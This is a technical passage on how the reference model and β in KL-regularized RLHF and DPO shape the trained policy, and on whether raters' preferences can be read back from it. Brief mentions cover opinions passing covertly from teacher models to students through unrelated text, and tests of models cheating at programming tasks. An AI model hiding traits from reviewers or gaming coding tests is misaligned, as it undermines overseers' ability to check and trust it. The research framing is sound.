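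The formula for the anchored policy predicts this. If each answer wins half its comparisons, the rewards are equal and the policy keeps the anchor's odds. The less common answer would have to win 95% of the comparisons to bring a 95/5 anchor back to 50/50 at β = 1, and 57% at β = 0.1. Some sequences that included GRPO couldn't restore balance with any mix, probably because GRPO learns only from answers that the current model gives.

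Opinions can also pass between models through text on unrelated subjects. Liu and colleagues had teacher models with opposite leanings answer questions on common sense, general knowledge and mathematics, then trained smaller models on sets of 5,000 answers. In every combination, the students' opinions differed in the same direction as their teachers'. Machine-written demonstrations can therefore give a reference model opinions that nobody chose and that a person checking the text would probably miss.

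Results from a commercial model also support this. In Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, researchers applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the released versions. The two versions behaved very similarly on tests of safety, moral dilemmas and cheating at programming tasks. The researchers limit this claim to Gemini. Google DeepMind's follow-up post, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, reports that removing demonstrations with an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. So one can't assume that developers approved of a trait just because the reference model has it.

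### Choosing a different anchor

The reference model is usually the fine-tuned model, as Lambert explains in *Regularization*, but it can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. This choice can affect the policy as much as the raters' preferences do. Suppose a base model gives A 50% of the time, fine-tuning lowers this to 10%, and raters prefer A 60% of the time. At β = 1, the policy gives A 60% of the time if the reference is the base model and 14% of the time if it is the fine-tuned model.

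A developer could also let the anchor trail behind the policy as a moving average. Write ρ for the anchor, and suppose that each update shifts its log-probabilities a fraction τ of the way towards the policy's:

log ρ_new = (1 − τ) log ρ + τ log π + constant

If the policy fully adjusts between updates, log π equals log ρ + r/β plus a constant, so each update adds τr/β to the anchor's log-probabilities. After T updates, the policy is the one the developer would have gotten by keeping the original anchor and using a weight of β/(1 + τT). Longer training therefore leaves the original model with less influence. With τ = 0.01 and β = 1, A overtakes B in the 10/90 example after about 442 updates. Averaging the networks' parameters is easier but only approximates this update rule.

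With several reference models π₁, …, π_K, the developer gives each a weight w_i, with the weights summing to 1, and maximizes

E[r(y)] − β Σ w_i KL(π‖π_i)

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the exact solution. Expanding the logarithms combines the penalties into one:

Σ w_i KL(π‖π_i) = KL(π‖π_mix) − log F

Here π_mix(y) = π₁(y)^w₁ × … × π_K(y)^w_K / F, and F is the number that makes these probabilities add up to 1. Since F doesn't depend on the policy, the usual formula applies with π_mix as the anchor:

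π*(y) ∝ π₁(y)^w₁ × … × π_K(y)^w_K × exp(r(y)/β)

If the base model and the fine-tuned model have equal weights, π_mix gives A 25% of the time. With the raters' preferences and β = 1, the policy gives A 33% of the time.

A logarithmic pool of the reference models, with weights that sum to 1, is a compromise among them. If they all have the same distribution, the pool has it too. A developer could in principle train one reference model for each community that the policy should represent. But a very low probability from any one model would come close to ruling a response out. If one of two models gives a response half the time and the other gives it once in a billion, equal weights reduce its probability to about 0.00002 before rescaling.

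Reversing the KL divergences avoids this, because the anchor becomes the ordinary average of the reference models and keeps every response that any of them gives. In the example, this anchor gives A 30% of the time and the policy gives it 40% of the time. In both versions, the developer decides how much each model counts.

### Training without a KL penalty

Many developers now leave out the KL penalty when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, points out that such rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than learned ones. GLM-5's developers dropped the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". In an OLMo 2 run with no penalty (β = 0), the reward climbed over about a million episodes while the divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated, which Lambert considers healthy.

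These developers still regularize, but mainly to limit the gap between the policy being trained and the copy that generates its samples. An agent that uses tools may take more than 20 turns to finish a task, so parts of its response may come from an older copy of the policy. The software that generates the samples may also compute slightly different probabilities from the training program. Several recent recipes skip updates for tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the trained policy and the sampling copy. This keeps the policy close to its recent versions without giving lasting weight to any particular earlier model.

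### Staying close anyway

Removing the KL penalty doesn't remove the starting model's influence. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning that used only a success-or-failure reward and no penalty. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The models could learn the new tasks with either method, but they lost much more of their earlier abilities with SFT.

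How much a model forgot depended on its KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task and in the opposite direction from the usual penalty. This divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition problem and 71% in the language models. Reinforcement learning produced less divergence for the same gain in accuracy.

To find out why, the researchers compared four training methods on the science questions. Two were on-policy, meaning they learned from the model's own current answers, and two learned from fixed answers. One method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. Only the source of the answers affected how close the model stayed to its starting point. Both on-policy methods stayed closer, including the one that simply imitated the model's own correct answers.

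*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin et al., 2025) also attributes reduced forgetting to on-policy data rather than the KL penalty. The paper found that SFT could cause much less forgetting if the model generated new training examples for every pass through the data, but that examples from the initial model alone weren't enough.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove a version of the result for rewards of 0 and 1. Under certain conditions, on-policy training converges to the fully successful policy closest to the starting model. If the network is flexible enough, that policy is the starting model restricted to correct answers. A KL-anchored policy approaches the same policy as β goes to zero. In this theory, then, the starting model still influences the final policy even if a developer drops the KL penalty.

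The proof treats training as a series of complete steps, in which the policy keeps its successful samples and then fits them exactly. Ordinary gradient steps instead produce the feedback described earlier, which favours the more common of two correct answers. Suppose the policy has one adjustable score per response, and its probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these scores. If A and B are both correct and P is the current success rate, their log-odds change at the rate

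(1 − P)(π(A) − π(B))

The feedback therefore stops only when the policy is always right.

A policy can lose the starting model's less common answers this way and still stay fairly close to it in KL divergence. Suppose A and B are both correct, and the starting model gives A 60% of the time, B 20% and wrong answers 20%. The closest policy that always answers correctly gives A 75% of the time and B 25%, with a divergence of 0.22 nats from the starting model. Always giving A has a divergence of 0.51 nats, while SFT on demonstrations that always give B would lead to a divergence of 1.61 nats.

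### What a penalty does to variety and correctness

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studied this loss in a simplified problem, finding paths through a graph. Without a KL penalty, variety kept falling even after the model reached perfect accuracy in training. A penalty preserved variety but sometimes reduced accuracy.

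The size of this trade-off varies widely between tasks. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built five kinds of problem with many correct solutions, and wrote programs that identify which solution an answer uses. They measured variety as the chance that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions. When they trained a three-billion-parameter model without a KL penalty, variety fell in 14 of 15 comparisons.

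They then trained a smaller model, with half a billion parameters, at six values of β from 0.001 to 0.3, using the initial model as the anchor. They compared this with a method called replay, which stores one example of every correct solution the model finds and trains the model on them all equally. The table shows two tasks, choosing ingredients under constraints and algebra. The last column is the chance that at least one of eight answers is correct.

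| Task | Method | Variety | Success in eight tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients | KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.931 | 82.5% |
| Ingredients | Replay | 0.557 | 79.7% |
| Algebra | KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.099 | 20.7% |
| Algebra | Replay | 0.039 | 81.6% |

On the ingredients task, the KL penalty did better than replay on both variety and correctness. The initial model already had a variety of 0.91, and the penalty preserved it. In algebra, the same penalty gave slightly more variety than replay but a much lower success rate. Averaged over the three tasks where the initial model's variety could be measured, a KL penalty that matched replay's variety gave somewhat lower correctness.

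The formula suggests why one value of β can have such different effects. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, β = 0.3 multiplies the odds of being correct by 28. If the initial model is right 10% of the time, the optimal policy is right 76% of the time, but if the initial model is right 0.1% of the time, the optimal policy is right only 2.7% of the time. The penalty preserves the initial model's errors as well as its variety, and neither reflects a rater's preference here, because d'Aliberti and colleagues used no raters in these experiments.

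## Can preferences be read back from an anchored policy?

The earlier sections derived the policy from a reward, an anchor and β. Someone studying a finished model has to work backwards from the policy. They can estimate how often the model gives each answer by sampling, but they may not know how the developer trained it. Suppose the model gives A and B equally often. They can conclude that the raters were indifferent between the two only if the anchor also gave A and B equally often.

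### The implicit reward

Take any policy π that gives a positive probability to the same responses as the anchor, and define

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

Putting this reward into the earlier formula for the optimal policy gives π_ref(y) × π(y)/π_ref(y), which is π(y). Every policy is therefore optimal for some reward, whatever the anchor and β. For a given anchor and β, that reward is unique up to a constant added to all the rewards for a prompt.

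Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call this the implicit reward in *Direct Preference Optimization* and base DPO on it. DPO adjusts the policy until differences in its implicit reward predict the raters' choices as well as possible. They prove that this loses no generality, because every reward equals the implicit reward of some policy, up to a constant for each prompt.

The table shows what a 50/50 policy implies about the raters under different anchors.

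| Anchor's share of A | Reward of A minus reward of B | Raters preferring A if β = 1 | Raters preferring A if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | β ln 9 | 90% | 55% |
| 1% | β ln 99 | 99% | 61% |
| 90% | −β ln 9 | 10% | 45% |

Someone who knows the policy π needs the anchor to tell which of two responses the raters preferred, and also needs β to tell by how much. Without the anchor, π doesn't rule out any reward, including the exact opposite of the true one, even if β is known. This is because π is optimal for any reward r when the anchor is proportional to π(y) exp(−r(y)/β).

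### Using the wrong anchor

*RewardBench* (2024) tests how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. For DPO models, the score is the implicit reward. The researchers also scored 14 of these models using only the policy's probabilities, without the reference model, and each model's average accuracy fell by 4.5 to 18 points. For Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, it fell from 82.2% to 64.2%. The losses were largest on safety and difficult chat questions, while accuracy on reasoning questions mostly stayed the same or rose slightly.

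Using a similar but incorrect reference model was even worse, and reduced accuracy to about the level of random guessing. The log-ratio then presumably reflects the differences between two base models more than the changes made by preference training. The same mistake may explain an odd result for three Qwen models, whose accuracy on easier chat questions rose by 25 to 36 points when the reference was left out. Their developers hadn't said which reference model they used, so the researchers may have picked the wrong one.

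*RM-Bench* (2024), another test of reward models, also found that scores dropped significantly without the reference. When the reference model is unavailable, *Reward Auditor* (2025) sets the reference probability of every response to 1. This has the same effect on the rewards as a uniform anchor, so a policy that gives two responses equal probability always appears indifferent between them.

Rewards inferred using the right anchor are still unreliable for rare responses. Raheja and Pochhi point out that the implicit reward is undefined where the reference model assigns zero probability and poorly calibrated where it assigns very little. If training raises a text's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, its implicit reward is 6.9β, even though the text is still so rare that hardly anyone will see it.

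### Preferences and ways of choosing

The same difficulty arises when a machine is used to infer what a person wants from their behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes a person as a reward plus a "planner", which turns that reward into behaviour and includes any biases. The paper proves that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

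The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. Anchored training gives a more realistic example. Its planner consists of the soft-response formula, β and the anchor, and changing the anchor alone can make any reward fit the observed behaviour.

One might hope to rule out silly explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails, because some of the simplest explanations are silly. Three of their examples are:

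- a planner that ignores the reward, combined with a reward of zero
- a planner that maximizes the immediate reward, combined with a reward for doing whatever the person does
- a planner that minimizes the immediate reward, combined with a penalty for doing whatever the person does

The first two have close equivalents here. Without knowing anything about the raters, one can explain any policy by treating it as its own anchor and setting the reward to zero, or by assuming a uniform anchor and setting the reward to β log π.

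The third example illustrates a more general problem. Behaviour stays the same if we reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner minimize it instead of maximizing it. A program that minimizes is also about as short as one that maximizes, so we can't use simplicity to tell what somebody wants from what they want to avoid.

A sensible account of a person has to specify which of their choices are mistakes. In one experiment, seeing the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods. Most of us would call that a bias, but wouldn't say the same of paying more for better chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that including this information makes the sensible account more complex than the silly ones that leave it out.

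This step is the weakest, and it is presented as a conjecture. Because human behaviour is complex, a sensible explanation of it could be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate it. The argument also seems to prove too much. One could similarly split the history of the universe into an empty starting state and a "law" that lists every later event, yet few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

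The comparison with physics is limited because a physicist who wants to predict events can test a theory on new ones, while someone who wants to help a person has to decide which parts of their behaviour to serve and which to correct. Even perfect predictions of the behaviour wouldn't settle that. The theorem that any reward fits also holds whether or not the conjecture about simplicity is true. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that one needs "normative assumptions" about what people value or what counts as rational. They think people already share such assumptions, since people often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes.

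### Observing more than one policy

Observing behaviour under different conditions can help recover preferences if the way of choosing stays the same. Suppose a developer trains two policies with the same raters and the same anchor, but at β = 1 and β = 0.1. The first gives A 14.3% of the time and the second 86.5%, so the log-odds of A are −1.79 and 1.86. The anchor contributes equally to both, so subtracting the first from the second cancels it. The difference, 3.65, equals the reward gap multiplied by 1/0.1 − 1/1, or 9. The gap is therefore 0.405, so 60% of raters prefer A. Substituting this back shows that the anchor gave A 10% of the time.

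When an agent makes several decisions in a row, even a known anchor and β aren't enough. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent with an entropy bonus. They assume that the observer knows its policy exactly, along with β, the discount factor γ and the chance that each action leads to each state. For any values v(s) that one cares to assign to the states, exactly one reward produces both those values and the observed policy:

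r(s, a) = β log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state. The observer can still choose one number per state freely, because n states and k actions give nk unknown rewards but only n(k − 1) independent probabilities. The extra terms are the potential-based shaping described earlier, with −v as the potential.

Suppose a student studies on half of their evenings and rests on the others. They may find both equally pleasant, or they may dislike studying but value a good exam result. Now suppose the exam moves further away, which lowers the weight on its result from 0.9 to 0.5, and the student studies on only 40% of evenings. With a uniform anchor and β = 1, studying must be 0.91 points less pleasant than resting but lead to a result worth 1.01 points more.

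Cao and colleagues prove that observing an agent under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also considers two experts who share a reward but act in different environments. But these results assume that the agent follows the soft-response formula with a known β. Armstrong and Mindermann note that more environments may not help if the planner is unknown. In the example with two values of β, the calculation would fail if the developer had also changed the anchor between runs.

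### Inferring payoffs in games

In a game, an observer can use both players' behaviour. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, consider zero-sum games with an entropy bonus and a known β. Taking logarithms of the first player's soft response gives, for each action a,

u₁(a, π₂) − u₁(1, π₂) = β log(π₁(a)/π₁(1))

where 1 stands for the player's first action. The second player's actions give similar equations. If the players have m and n actions, there are m + n − 2 equations for mn payoffs, which is too few even when each player has only two actions.

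Liao and colleagues therefore assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of d known features, such as the price a firm charges. They prove that behaviour determines the weights uniquely if and only if d of the equations are independent. If fewer are independent, their method estimates the whole set of payoffs that fit the behaviour.

In the earlier example, the row player won 2 when both players chose their first action, won 1 when both chose their second, and lost 1 when they differed. With an entropy bonus at β = 1, the row player chose its first action 48.9% of the time and the column player chose its first action 39.1% of the time. An observer who knows the payoff when they differ, but not the two payoffs when they match, has two equations and two unknowns. Solving them gives 1.98 and 0.99, which differ from the true payoffs only because the probabilities are rounded.

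The result is much worse if the observer has the wrong anchor. With the 90/10 anchor, the players chose their first actions 90.7% and 41.6% of the time. An observer who assumed a uniform anchor would conclude that the row player loses 1.03 when both players choose their first action and 4.92 when both choose their second, although both outcomes are actually prizes.

An observer who doesn't know β can't determine the stakes. In the version with the entropy bonus, prizes of 5 and 3 at β = 2 produce the same behaviour as prizes of 2 and 1 at β = 1. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* estimates β and the payoffs together by assuming that the observer knows the overall size of the payoff weights. The solution is then unique if and only if there are enough independent equations and the players don't both choose uniformly at random. The second condition excludes ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where the stakes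 don't affect the equilibrium.

In simulated games with ten actions per player, five features and a true β of 2, the method estimated the weights with an average error of 0.124 from 10,000 observations while also estimating β. A standard method given the true β had an average error of 0.140. Its error rose to 0.503 when it assumed β = 1 and to 1.045 when it assumed β = 4. These two errors are close to those expected from halving and doubling, respectively, weights whose overall size is 1.

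So the method still needs outside information, but about the size of the payoffs rather than β. If the assumed size is wrong, the estimate of β is wrong by the same factor, but the relative weights of the features are still accurate. The simulated players also followed the soft-response formula exactly, which real players may not do. A good fit to one game wouldn't prove that real players follow the formula, because a QRE with flexible enough disturbances can fit any single game.

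### The policy or the change?

If the anchor and β are known, the policy's change from the anchor is better evidence of raters' preferences than the policy itself. In the usual example, the anchor gives A 10% of the time and β = 1. The policy gives A only 14% of the time, but A's odds have risen by a factor of 1.5, which correctly implies that 60% of raters preferred A. This fits the earlier result that π/π_ref ranks responses by their Borda scores.

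Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* that, after DPO, ranking a pair of responses by probability and by implicit reward gives the same order only about 50% of the time. The reference model is one reason the two rankings often differ. In a popular set of comparisons, even a reference model already trained on preferences gave the rejected response a higher probability in about 45% of pairs.

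It is less clear how faithfully the implicit reward matches the raters' choices. In *RM-Bench*, DPO models did better than ordinary reward models trained on the same comparisons. In *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on diverse preferences, a DPO model from the Tülu 3 family scored 55.4, while a dedicated reward model of similar size scored 70.0. Those two models had different training, so *RM-Bench* is the fairer comparison of the methods.

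Yuan and colleagues consider the disagreement a flaw in DPO, since users see the policy's responses, not its change from the anchor. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response about 20 times as often as the preferred one, and training has reduced this ratio to 2.7. At β = 1, DPO's update for this pair has already fallen to 12% of its maximum strength, although the policy still favours the rejected response. Their method, HyPO, treats the reference model as neutral whenever it favours the rejected response. On two tests of following instructions, HyPO scored an average of 41% higher than DPO in relative terms.

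But HyPO also makes it harder to infer the raters' preferences. With the 10/90 anchor, β = 1 and 60% of raters preferring A, the policy that exactly minimizes its loss produces A 42% of the time. An observer who read the policy directly would infer that most raters preferred B, while one who used the implicit reward would infer that 87% preferred A. An observer therefore has to know the training objective as well as the anchor and β.

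### Does the model have preferences?

When a model chooses B more often than the alternatives, people often say it prefers B. This is fine as a description of the policy, but inferring that the raters preferred B assumes a uniform anchor, one that gives every option the same probability.

Two hypothetical developers both use β = 1. The first starts with a model that gives A 10% of the time, and 60% of that developer's raters prefer A. The second starts with a model that gives A half the time, and 86% of that developer's raters prefer B. Both end up with a model that gives B 86% of the time. "The model prefers B" describes both models' behaviour equally well, but most of the first developer's raters prefer A.

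An implicit reward isn't by itself evidence of a preference, because every policy has an implicit reward. If a developer fine-tunes a model only on written demonstrations, the log-ratio between the new model and the old one still defines a reward, even though nobody compared any responses.

A model could also have a preference in a more demanding sense. Cao and colleagues want to know an agent's reward, and not just its policy, because the reward should predict what the agent will do when its environment changes. One could test a claimed preference for B the same way, by penalizing B or making A easier to obtain, and checking whether a single reward predicts the new choices with the same anchor and β. A reward that passed would help predict the model's choices. But if the tester had assumed a uniform anchor, the reward for the first developer's model would rank B above A, although most of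 that developer's raters preferred A.
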